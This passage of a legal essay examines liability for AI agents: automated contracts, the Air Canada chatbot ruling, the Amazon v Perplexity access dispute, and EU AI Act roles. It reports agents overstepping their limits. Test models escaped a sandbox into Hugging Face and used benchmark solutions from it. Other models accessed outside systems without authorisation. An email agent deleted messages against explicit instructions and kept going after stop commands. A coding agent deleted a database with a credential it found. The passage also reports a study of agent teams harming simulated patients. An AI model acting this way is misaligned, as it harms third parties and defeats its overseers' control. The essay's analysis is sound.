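The United Nations commission on trade law has written rules for such disputes, the Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025), which have no force until a country enacts them. Article 5 prevents a party from escaping a contract solely because no person reviewed it. Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated action. If they have not, the action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. UNCITRAL's guide lists factors for identifying this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its operating limits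 and who benefited from the action. The person need not have known about the individual steps. These rules point to the furniture maker, and under article 7 an unexpected outcome is not enough to avoid attribution.

Article 8 offers a narrow way out. The other party cannot rely on an automated action if two conditions are met:

- the party to whom the action belongs could not reasonably have expected it;
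- the other party knew, or should have known, that the first party did not expect it.

The furniture maker would probably fail on the second condition. The supplier received an order for ordinary foam at its own price. It had never seen the instruction and had no reason to suspect that one existed. The answer could change if the agent had asked the supplier for a fire certificate in an earlier email and then ordered foam without one, or if it had ordered far more foam than a furniture maker could plausibly use.

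If the supplier also uses an agent, perhaps nobody there reads either message. UNCITRAL considered a general rule for establishing a person's state of mind in automated dealings, but left the matter to judges. Under the words "should have known", a court can still ask what a reasonable supplier would have understood from the messages its software received. This is closer to Jonathan Mance's dissent in *Quoine v B2C2* than to the majority's search for the programmer's beliefs. But countries may leave out article 8. During the drafting, there was concern that a special rule was unnecessary and might interfere with national contract law.

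The main state statute in the United States is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which 49 states have adopted. Ohio's version, reproduced in Trellis' *Automated transaction contracts terms*, allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing. The drafters had programs with fixed rules in mind, but in their official commentary they anticipated software that could learn and act autonomously, and left courts free to interpret "electronic agent" accordingly. They also described an electronic agent as a tool, and wrote that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results.

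The law treats a human purchasing agent differently from a tool, and the difference matters when an order is strange. A principal can escape a deal if the agent had no authority to make it and the other side had no good reason to believe otherwise. The user of a tool cannot make that argument, though the ordinary rules on mistake may still help. The foam order would probably bind the maker on either view, since the agent had the maker's account and payment credential and was buying normal stock. If it had bought a delivery van instead, the maker would be better off under the rules for human agents, because it could argue that the agent had no authority to buy one.

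Businesses can reduce this uncertainty by agreeing beforehand what happens when software makes an odd offer. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft of standard terms, prepared with UNCITRAL for the European Law Institute, a law reform body. The Institute has not approved the May 2026 version. Agreed terms would suit companies that trade with each other regularly, but would not help with a supplier that the agent has just found online.

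Even if an order is binding, the maker may still have a claim against the agent builder for the loss. The Model Law leaves such claims to other rules.

Outsiders also rely on information from a company's software. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. According to the chatbot's answer, customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. This was wrong, though the answer linked to a page with the correct policy. Moffatt bought a ticket and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused. As British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal understood the airline's defence, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

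The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal also saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another. It awarded Moffatt 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

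The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and binds no other court. It also rests on negligent misrepresentation, not contract, so it does not establish that a chatbot can change a company's terms. Its reasoning on responsibility would apply at least as strongly to an agent that can act. In practice, though, an agent with access to the refund system might have paid Moffatt, leaving Air Canada to try to recover the money.

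### Whose permission counts on a website

To shop, book or collect information, an agent often has to use someone else's site. The user may have given the agent a password, but the site's owner may object to the agent using it. In the United States, this dispute falls under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal statute against hacking. The CFAA punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and allows some victims to sue.

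An earlier case favoured site owners. Power Ventures ran a service that brought a user's social media contacts together on one page, and Facebook told it to stop using Facebook's site. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Facebook in 2016. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the ruling means that a platform can withdraw a company's access even if users have shared their passwords with that company, and that the company breaks the law if it continues after a formal demand to stop.

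Amazon relied on this ruling when it sued Perplexity in November 2025. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon had told Perplexity before and after the launch that the assistant was not welcome. Perplexity chose not to send a signal that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. In March 2026 a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains a defendant until the case is decided. The court thought Perplexity probably had the users' permission but not Amazon's.

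The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) found for the court that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the user's machine. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions, but only the user's browser exchanges data with Amazon. Because the CFAA applies to people and companies, and the assistant is neither, Smith treated it as the user's tool for accessing Amazon. He also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary shoppers accomplices to a federal crime. Amazon's claim under California's computer crime statute failed for the same reason.

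Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The appeal concerned only the preliminary injunction, and the case has gone back to the district court.

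Since the appeals court found that Perplexity had not accessed the site, it did not have to decide whose permission counts. The 2016 Power Ventures ruling still favours the site owner when a company itself enters the site. Smith points out that the judges in that case assumed it was Power Ventures that accessed Facebook. Stockopedia reported that at the June hearing in the Amazon case, Judge Eric Tung suggested the user could be seen as "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters. If the court had taken that view, Amazon's objection would probably have prevailed.

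Much now depends on where the software runs. Some agents use a browser in the supplier's data centre, so the supplier's machines contact the site directly. Smith left open whether a supplier with more control over its assistant might itself gain access. Two shopping agents could therefore look identical to a shopper, yet one could be lawful and the other unlawful.

Amazon can also forbid agents in its customer terms, but enforcing those terms would mean acting against people who are trying to buy something from it. It may also have a claim against Perplexity in tort, a question Smith did not decide.

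### An intrusion that nobody ordered

Perplexity's assistant went to Amazon because a user sent it there. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, although no person had told them to go there. Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but did not know who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. The company had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on a benchmark of hacking skills, and the models had taken solutions to the test from Hugging Face's live database.

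Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets, but it had to rebuild some systems and replace credentials. At the time of the announcement, it was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customer or partner data. OpenAI later said that the models had also used four accounts on four other services.

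OpenAI was the model's developer, deployer and user, so there is no customer to share the blame. Hacking laws are difficult to apply because they require a particular state of mind. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* says the conduct would probably fall under the CFAA if a human had done it, but no individual directed it. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains that the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires the offender to intend to gain access and know that the access is unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in the Act because it predates systems that can find and exploit weaknesses on their own. Parliament would have to decide whether carelessly or recklessly releasing such a system should be a crime.

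A California court may have to address the question first. On 29 September a nonprofit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) sets out LASST's legal theory. LASST alleges that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's computers without permission, or caused someone or something else to do so, in breach of the same California statute that Amazon used. The group cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents' autonomy. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

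The Ninth Circuit's decision in the Amazon case does not obviously help OpenAI. If an agent is a tool and its user is the one accessing the computer, then OpenAI appears to be the user, because it ran the test. LASST will find it harder to prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly". AB 316 removes a defence, but the claimant must still prove knowledge.

OpenAI's own statement supports both sides. The test instructed the models to attempt advanced attacks, and OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse such work, but the attacks were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running without proper safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lends this some support. Ignored warnings would be strong evidence of carelessness,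 but knowing that agents might escape from a test is different from knowing that they are entering a particular company's computers. A court would have to read the law's mental-state requirement unusually broadly to cover the first kind of knowledge. LASST must also show that it is entitled to sue over an intrusion into someone else's computers.

Soon after the OpenAI incident, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of three organisations during security tests, according to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026).

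### One action under several laws

The Hugging Face intrusion raises legal issues beyond computer crime. The agents downloaded private code and data and made some of it publicly accessible, which raises intellectual property questions (Ritti, 2026, *OpenAI agent breach strains IP rules built around human conduct*). Alabama's attorney general opened a consumer protection investigation and demanded documents from OpenAI (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). HSF Kramer advises organisations responding to such an incident to expect several simultaneous reporting deadlines.

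Less dramatic actions can also fall under several laws. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, connect nine types of agent with the legislation that their actions trigger. They argue that an agent's internal design says little about its legal position, since most agents work in much the same way. The relevant facts are the field in which the agent operates, what it does to outside systems and whose rights it affects. Part of their mapping looks like this:

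| What the agent does | EU rules it may trigger |
|---|---|
| Answers customers and pays refunds | AI Act transparency duties; data protection law (GDPR) for personal data in queries and orders; Digital Services Act if it operates on an online platform |
| Screens and ranks job applicants | AI Act rules for high-risk systems; GDPR limits on automated decisions |
| Writes and deploys code | AI Act transparency duties; Cyber Resilience Act if the code goes into digital products |
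| Checks invoices and triggers payments | GDPR for staff and supplier data; AI Act high-risk rules if it assesses creditworthiness; financial services law if it gives investment advice |
| Writes and publishes marketing | AI Act duties on transparency and on marking AI-generated content; GDPR rules on profiling; ePrivacy rules; Digital Services Act if it publishes on platforms |

A deployer can move an agent from one legal category to another without changing the software. If someone asks the furniture maker's invoice-checking agent to decide which private customers may pay in instalments, the agent is now assessing people's creditworthiness, which the AI Act classifies as high-risk. The GDPR already applies, but the AI Act's duties for that category do not. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed them until December 2027 at the earliest, according to the National Law Review's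 *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider should start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. This is sensible, but an inventory of intended actions would have missed the deletion at PocketOS, where an agent deleted a database because it found a credential that allowed it to. Their entry for coding agents covers writing, testing and deploying code. The inventory also needs to list what each credential within the agent's reach permits, including credentials that nobody meant the agent to use.

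If the rental firms had been in the EU, the deletion would also have created duties under the GDPR. The accidental loss of personal data counts as a breach even if no outsider sees the data. PocketOS would have had to inform the rental firms without undue delay. Each firm would then have had 72 hours to notify its regulator of a loss caused by the use of a credential it had not known existed, unless the loss was unlikely to put people's rights at risk.

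When a buyer and seller are in different countries, more than one country's law could govern their contract. The EU's Rome I Regulation lets businesses choose which law governs a contract between them. If they don't choose, the law of the seller's country normally governs a sale of goods. The furniture maker's agent may have accepted the foam supplier's standard terms by ticking a box, and those terms may name a foreign law and a foreign court. The maker would then have to argue about the missing fire certificate under rules nobody at the company had read.

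For harm outside a contract, the Rome II Regulation generally points to the law of the country where the damage occurs. A company whose agent can log in to systems in twenty countries may therefore face claims under the laws of all twenty. Public law uses other tests, which vary by statute. The EU AI Act can apply to a provider or deployer outside the EU if people use the system's output inside it, while the Computer Misuse Act depends on a sufficient link with the UK. A company that gives an agent a new account abroad should check which countries' laws apply, ideally before the agent uses the account.

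## Composition: many components and many companies

Three companies supplied parts of the furniture maker's purchasing agent, but the furniture maker has a contract with only one of them, the agent builder. When the agent orders the wrong foam, the furniture maker has to find out which company made the mistake, and there may not be a single mistake that explains the order.

### The parts and their suppliers

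For the purchasing agent, control over the parts might look like this:

| Part | Who supplies it | Who configures it | Who can change it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model developer | Agent builder, by choosing a version and writing the built-in instructions | Model developer, by updating or withdrawing the version |
| Orchestration software | Agent builder, perhaps using an open-source framework | Agent builder, and the furniture maker within the settings on offer | Agent builder |
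| Tools | Supplier portals, the bank, the email service | Whoever connects them | The operator of each service |
| Memory | Agent builder provides the storage | Purchasing manager, through instructions | Builder, maker and the agent itself, which adds notes as it works |
| Sub-agent | Another software company | The purchasing agent, which writes the instructions for each task | The sub-agent's supplier |

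In the last row, no person writes the instructions. The builder decides how the purchasing agent hands over work, but the content of each handover depends on the model's output that day.

Builders have economic reasons to divide work among agents. According to *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026), an agent with a narrow task costs less to build and test, and the builder can reuse it in other products. But the agents then need coordination. The orchestration software may split up the task, choose an agent for each piece, pass files between agents, resolve contradictions, have one agent review another's work and stop for human approval. It may also send easier work to cheaper models. A maker that tested its agent with one model could therefore find that a different model handled the foam order.

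### A failure without a faulty part

An agent can cause harm even when every part of it does what its designer specified. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens. They asked either one agent or a team of nine, all running on the same model, to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

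The agents had 400 synthetic patient records and two goals: catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. The researchers chose figures that made it impossible to meet both. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the lowest possible average was $1,445. The agents had to decide how many cases to miss to save money, and a missed case was fatal, according to the task description.

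In the team, a project manager agent divided the program into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coding agents, which could not message each other. A run can end badly when each coder finishes its module as instructed but nobody tests the assembled program on real records, so nobody notices that it sends home patients with sepsis. It can also end badly when one coder notices the problem but leaves it alone because it lies outside that coder's module. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that keeping to an assigned task is often sensible, since an agent that rewrites other agents' work uninvited can also do damage.

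The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Anthropic models. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, writing a program that recommends news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company that has tested a model only as a single agent therefore cannot predict how a team of agents using that model will behave, and a team's good result on one task does not carry over to the next.

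To find the cause, the researchers had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the whole program, discovered the harm and tried to fix it. Across the models, single agents caught 24 points more sepsis cases than teams. Controlling for those three behaviours reduced the difference to about 4 points, which was no longer statistically significant. The researchers attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders in a group fail to help.

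They also tried to repair the teams. The gains below are for the sepsis task, compared with an ordinary team.

| Change to the team | Additional sepsis cases caught (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Group chat for all nine agents | 13 |
| Safety document, written before the work is divided | 15 |
| One coder appointed as safety lead | 26 |
| Safety lead and safety document together | 32 |

The safety lead was responsible for the finished system and could change any file. Having agents review each other's modules did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not close the gap either. Combining the lead with the document also worked best on the news task, although with Opus 4.6 the team was still 8 points behind. In a third set of tests, on writing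 consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised teams running on Opus 4.1 above the single agent.

The evidence for diffusion of responsibility is weaker outside the sepsis task. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All the models came from one developer, and the model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, though it had to support its findings with quotations. The teams' programs were not simply broken, because a program that treats fewer patients also costs less. The remedies may be the most useful part of the study for a negligence claim, because a builder that sells teams of agents after November 2026 will find it harder to argue that nobody knew of a precaution.

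### Knowledge in one company, control in another

All nine agents in the experiment used one developer's model and one research team's software. Commercial agents also pass information between companies. Suppose the instruction about certified foam was lost when the purchasing agent passed the order to the sub-agent. The sub-agent's order form has fields for material, quantity, price and delivery date, but none for certificates. The builder's software fills in those fields and discards the rest of the order, so the sub-agent finds the cheapest foam that matches the form.

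The model developer may know from its own tests that models tend to pass on incomplete instructions, but it doesn't know about this furniture maker. The sub-agent's supplier knows what its form leaves out, but not that a customer will use the sub-agent to buy goods that must resist fire. The furniture maker knows why the certificate is essential, but has never seen the form. The system's builder comes closest to knowing all of this because it connected the parts, but it sells to many trades and may know little about upholstery.

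Reed and colleagues see this division throughout the AI supply chain. Developers know their models' limitations but not how customers will use the models. The companies in the middle adapt the models for the settings where harm occurs, but they are often smaller and less technically capable. The final users understand their own business but may not know about faults that others have already identified. A supplier may keep information about a risk confidential, or may not realise that it has created one. A risk may also arise only from the interaction of several parts, and then it does not show until the agent is in use. Reed and colleagues call the result "accountability fragmentation", a term from a 2023 study of algorithmic supply chains by Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh.

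In theory, the maker could demand the missing information in its contract. Reed and colleagues doubt that this will work well, because a buyer has to know what to ask for and suppliers will resist making promises about unpredictable behaviour. Regulators can strengthen the buyer's position. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority requires financial firms to ensure that their outsourcing suppliers disclose developments that could affect the service, cooperate with the regulator and give access to data and premises. Suppliers responded by offering contracts written for the financial sector. A furniture maker negotiating with a software company has no such regulator to support it.

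Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated user primarily responsible but also consider what each supplier contributed, knew and could have prevented. Their argument is a stronger reason for regulators to reach suppliers than to excuse the user. A company can check what a product delivers without understanding how it works. The furniture maker could not inspect the sub-agent's form, but it could have looked for a fire certificate before putting the foam into chairs.

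This is harder when the harm occurs before anyone sees a result. According to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a human supervisor needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act and a procedure to follow for oversight to be effective. The purchasing manager had the authority to stop the 48,000-euro payment, but the information that would have prompted her to do so was in a message between two companies' software.

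### Model and system in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act deals with the supply chain by separating models from systems. Hacker and Holweg describe a model as a mathematical function, y = f(x; θ), that turns an input x into an output y using parameters θ set by training. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. Under the Act, a model can have a provider but not a deployer, because only a system can go into service.

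A company that develops a general-purpose model has its own duties, which the EU's AI Office enforces. The duties of a system's provider depend mainly on what the system is for, and national authorities generally enforce them. If a company builds a high-risk system on someone else's general-purpose model, both sets of duties apply. Article 53 requires the model developer to give the system's provider the information it needs to comply. This partly answers the complaint about missing knowledge, but the information is general. As Reed and colleagues note, a developer must document known biases in its training data, but it probably cannot predict how the risks will differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London.

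Hacker and Holweg and Nannini and colleagues agree that an AI agent meets the Act's definition of an AI system. In the foam example, the agent builder is the provider of that system and the furniture maker is its deployer. These roles can change. Under Article 25, a deployer, distributor or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
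- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards;
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

The earlier provider is then no longer the provider of the altered system, but usually still has to cooperate and supply information. The third rule could apply to the furniture maker if it used its invoice-checking agent for credit decisions. Once the postponed duties apply, the maker might have to produce technical documentation for software it did not write.

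Smaller additions have less effect, as when a company connects a model to a searchable collection of its own documents. Hacker and Holweg treat the collection as part of the system because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the company does not become the provider of a general-purpose model.

Osmond and Jego think the distinction between provider and deployer "collapses" for agents built from several parts. In their example, a deployer turns a freely available model into an agent with access to a live database. They argue that the Act provides no clear framework for attributing liability for the agent's behaviour.

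However, Article 3(68) of the Act, which Hacker and Holweg discuss, calls this company a "downstream provider", meaning the provider of an AI system that integrates a model. If the company also uses the system in its business, it is the deployer too. Having both sets of duties may be burdensome, but the two roles remain distinct.

Osmond and Jego's argument about liability is stronger. The Act imposes duties concerning design, documentation and oversight but does not settle who must compensate a victim when two companies' parts combine badly. The roles are also unclear when someone joins several finished agents. If the maker's IT staff connect the purchasing agent to a delivery-planning agent from another supplier, they may have created a new system and become its provider, or they may only be using two systems side by side.

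Hacker and Holweg want oversight to shift towards the orchestration layer, where interactions between agents create new risks. The sepsis experiment supports them, because an inspector who tested Mythos Preview only as a single agent would have missed the 59-point fall in its result when it worked with other agents. The most effective remedies also changed the orchestration, specifically which agent was in charge and what the others knew about the common goal.

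Even so, the Act would do little about the foam. Buying upholstery materials is not a high-risk use, so the builder would mainly have transparency duties, which are limited. Hacker and Holweg think an agent that books restaurant tables need not disclose that it is an AI when it emails the restaurant, because the person reading the email is not interacting with the system directly. Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* criticises the Act's security rules because some duties to address risks apply only to model providers, while agent providers face general cybersecurity requirements. It adds that the Act's list of attacks omits prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read.

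### One agent or many

It can be difficult to say where one agent ends and another begins. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates this with a story set in 2030. A man accepts his AI assistant's offer to speed up his home internet. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult another company's model and send out small open-source agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI comes to his door because some agent used default passwords to join other people's networks, including a defence contractor's. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the version of the assistant recorded in the logs.

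The assistant and its copies could count as one agent, because they began as identical software, or as eighteen, because each had its own task and memory. If agents are counted by shared goals, the other company's model might belong to the same agent. Arbel and colleagues list further difficulties. An agent may exist only for minutes. Its owner may replace its parts one by one until little of the original is left. Someone may copy the model alone or with the whole conversation. Nobody can reliably read an agent's goals from the numbers inside the model.

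How to count agents depends on the purpose of the count. Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which connects an AI's action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which separates the AIs themselves into lasting units with coherent goals. A claim for damages under present law needs only thin identity. Suppose ten copies of a program searched for foam and one of them found the uncertified offer. If the builder's software started all ten, the injured customer doesn't need to know whether they were one agent or ten, because the action can be traced to the builder and the furniture maker either way. If one of the ten was the other supplier's sub-agent, the customer needs to know which copy found the offer, because that may add a defendant.

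A model's name in a log is weak evidence on this point. It may identify the developer, which probably had nothing to do with the order, and one agent can impersonate another. The account and credential the agent used are better leads. Arbel and colleagues also observe that people who fear liability have a reason to keep their agents' actions hard to trace, and that starting another copy of a model is far easier than stealing a human identity. Several researchers have therefore proposed identifiers for agents.

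Copies also make it harder to determine what a company knew. One copy of the purchasing agent might read a supplier's warning that the foam has no certificate while another copy places the order. A court can ask whether the warning reached the furniture maker's account, and whether the maker or the builder should have made sure the copy placing the order received it. It does not have to decide whether "the agent" knew.

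Imposing legal penalties on AI agents themselves requires thick identity. Arbel and colleagues compare the problem to identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna is blamed for everything Betty does, and Betty does not care about her sister, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. They expect penalties on agents to become necessary because owners cannot monitor every decision, and they propose a new kind of legal entity to make such penalties possible. The injured customer's claim can proceed before this harder problem is solved.

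### Mapping the foam order

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a diagram for tracing responsibility through several agents and companies. Each person, company and AI agent is a point on the diagram, and arrows show who influenced whom. Each arrow has a label describing the influence, such as a design choice or an instruction, and a weight (heavy, moderate or light) for how much that influence should count in law. An AI agent cannot be liable, so the arrows leading to it are used to identify the people and companies that shaped its behaviour.

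Three kinds of evidence determine the weight of each arrow. The goals the system was designed to pursue stand in for intent. The outcomes it could predict, including any risks recorded in its logs, stand in for foresight. Its safeguards show how much care the designer took. In the main example, a user asks an agent for a market report, and the agent sends out sub-agents that copy protected material. If the user asked innocently and the software never revealed the sub-agents, the user's arrow is light and the developer's is heavy. If the user told the agent to get around a competitor's access restrictions, both arrows are heavy.

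For the foam order, again assuming that the instruction went missing in the handover, the diagram might contain these arrows:

| Arrow | Influence | Evidence needed | Plausible weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent builder to purchasing agent | Software that discards whatever the form has no field for | Design documents, code history, test reports | Heavy if tests had revealed lost instructions, moderate if nobody tested handovers |
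| Sub-agent's supplier to sub-agent | A form without a field for certificates | Product documentation, earlier complaints | Moderate, or light if the documentation gave a clear warning |
| Model developer to purchasing agent | A general-purpose model | Records of known faults, information given to the builder | Light, unless it concealed a relevant fault |
| Purchasing manager to purchasing agent | The instruction to buy certified foam | The instruction and its date | Light |
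| Furniture maker to purchasing agent | Permission to pay without approval | Account settings, internal emails | Moderate |
| Purchasing agent to sub-agent | The incomplete order | The message itself | No liability of its own, but it connects the builder's design to the purchase |

The diagram helps separate the builder's design from the manager's instruction, which a quick reading of the events might reduce to "the agent bought the wrong foam". But its arrows need different weights for different claims. When the customer sues over the burn, the maker's failure to check the foam before using it should have its own arrow, probably a heavy one. That failure hardly affects the maker's claim against the builder for the 48,000 euros, because the agent had already spent the money.

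Mukherjee and Chang leave factual causation and damages to the ordinary rules. They offer no formula for the weights and compare the weighing to other balancing tests judges use. Two experts could therefore draw the same arrows and disagree about every weight, although a court could at least see from the diagram where they disagree.

The method works best when good evidence already exists. Mukherjee and Chang apply it to an accident in October 2023, when another car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise driverless taxi. The taxi's software misclassified the impact as a side collision and pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. One company had designed the software, and its recall notice and an outside investigation described the error. In their main example, they assume that the claimant obtains the developer's design documents, internal safety test reports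 and a log in which the agent flagged a high probability of infringement, but a purchasing agent may not record such a warning.

The foam dispute would also involve documents from several companies. The builder did not train the model and probably cannot say what the training rewarded, so the model developer holds that evidence. Claimants in American courts have broad powers to demand documents, while courts in continental Europe generally order disclosure more sparingly. The furniture maker can document its own arrows from its files, but it would have to request the sub-agent's form from a company with which it has no contract and which it may want to sue.

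## Persistence: memory, change over time and stopping an agent

The purchasing agent ran for three weeks, long enough that it could have lost the instruction about certified foam on its own, rather than in an exchange between two companies' software. An agent's behaviour can also change over a long run, and stopping the agent involves more than shutting down a single program.

### Four things that persist

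| What persists | In the foam case | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| The running task | The job of keeping the workshop in stock | Someone stops the orchestration software or cancels the job |
| Stored memory | Notes on suppliers, prices and past orders | Someone deletes or corrects the notes |
| Standing permissions | The payment credential, email and supplier accounts | The bank or service revokes them, or they expire |
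| Effects | Foam in the workshop, money paid, chairs sold | Usually only a further act, such as a refund or recall |

If the purchasing manager stops the software, the payment credential stays valid, and any other program with a copy can still use it. If she wipes the agent's memory instead, she may delete the foam instruction too, and the agent will keep buying.

### How an instruction gets lost

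A language model keeps nothing between calls, so the orchestration software has to resend whatever the model needs, including the user's instructions and the results so far. The model can accept only a limited amount of text, called its context window. An agent's context window fills up with data as well as conversation, according to Tom's Hardware. The software then replaces the contents with a shorter version and continues from that. This step, called compaction, loses detail.

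Many agents also write notes to a file or database. Before a later step, the software searches the notes and gives the model those that seem relevant. The model might therefore not receive the foam instruction even if it is still saved in a note. For example, the note might mention fire safety while the software searches for cheap upholstery foam.

Small risks of losing an instruction add up over a long run, just as small risks of harm do. Suppose the context window fills every 400 actions and each compaction has a 98% chance of keeping the instruction. Over 10,800 actions, the software compacts the text 27 times, and the chance that the instruction survives them all is 0.98²⁷, or about 58%. A one-day trial would include only one compaction.

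Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, reported a loss of this kind in February 2026. She had connected OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to her email and asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It went ahead without asking her. In a post reproduced on software developer Simon Willison's blog, Yue wrote that the request had worked on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction. A screenshot shows her telling the agent to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m. while it kept running commands. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that she eventually had to intervene physically.

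The published accounts rely on Yue and give the same outline, but they differ on how much email was deleted. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records an attempt to delete emails, while the OECD's AI-generated summary mentions hundreds of deleted messages. According to Fortune (2026), the researcher Kate Crawford told an industry conference that the agent had deleted the entire inbox.

Yue herself also blames compaction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find from the agent's files, but had not worked out whether she had missed one. To prove the cause, she would need the text the model received before and after the compaction.

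Although the cause is unproven, the case makes lost instructions easier to foresee. Tom's Hardware considered it almost inevitable that an instruction given only in the chat would eventually disappear. If so, an agent builder can expect the loss and can guard against it by having its software resend chosen instructions with every call. The agent told Yue afterwards that it would save her request as a permanent rule, so the software apparently had a place for one. A user who types a limit into a chat box has no obvious reason to know that it may not last. The furniture maker would be in a weaker position if the builder had told customers in its manual to enter permanent rules separately and the purchasing manager had ignored this.

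### When a changed agent needs a new assessment

An agent's behaviour can change over time even if its instructions stay the same. Nannini and colleagues describe emergent behavioural drift, which can occur when an agent finds new ways to combine its tools or when its accumulated memory alters its decisions. They distinguish this from normal adaptation, such as choosing among documented tools, which the provider can foresee and test. Retraining the model on data from its use falls in between and may require a new assessment if the provider did not plan for it.

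The distinction matters because the EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before a high-risk system goes on the market. A "substantial modification" requires a new one. Under Article 3(23), a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and if it also does one of two things:

- affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems;
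- alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

An agent that decides which private customers may pay in instalments is a high-risk example. If its builder switches to a model it never assessed, the change meets the first part of the test. The second part depends on how the new model performs. A model that wrongly refuses more applicants affects accuracy, while one that reaches the same decisions at lower cost may not affect compliance. The builder has to repeat its tests to find out. It can reduce the problem by describing planned updates, and the performance they must maintain, in the initial assessment.

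Adding a tool to an agent may matter more than changing its model. A tool that lets the agent send refusals no employee has seen affects human oversight, and adding it is probably a substantial modification. A furniture maker that adds such a tool itself may take over the provider's duties under Article 25.

Accumulated memory is the hardest case. Suppose an agent keeps notes on late payers and, after some months, refuses most applicants from one district. The builder planned for the notes but not for this pattern, and the pattern probably affects compliance. Yet no one made the change on a particular day, and it may have gone unnoticed.

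The European Commission's Blue Guide, which explains EU product rules, does not resolve this. It treats changed software as a new product if three conditions hold:

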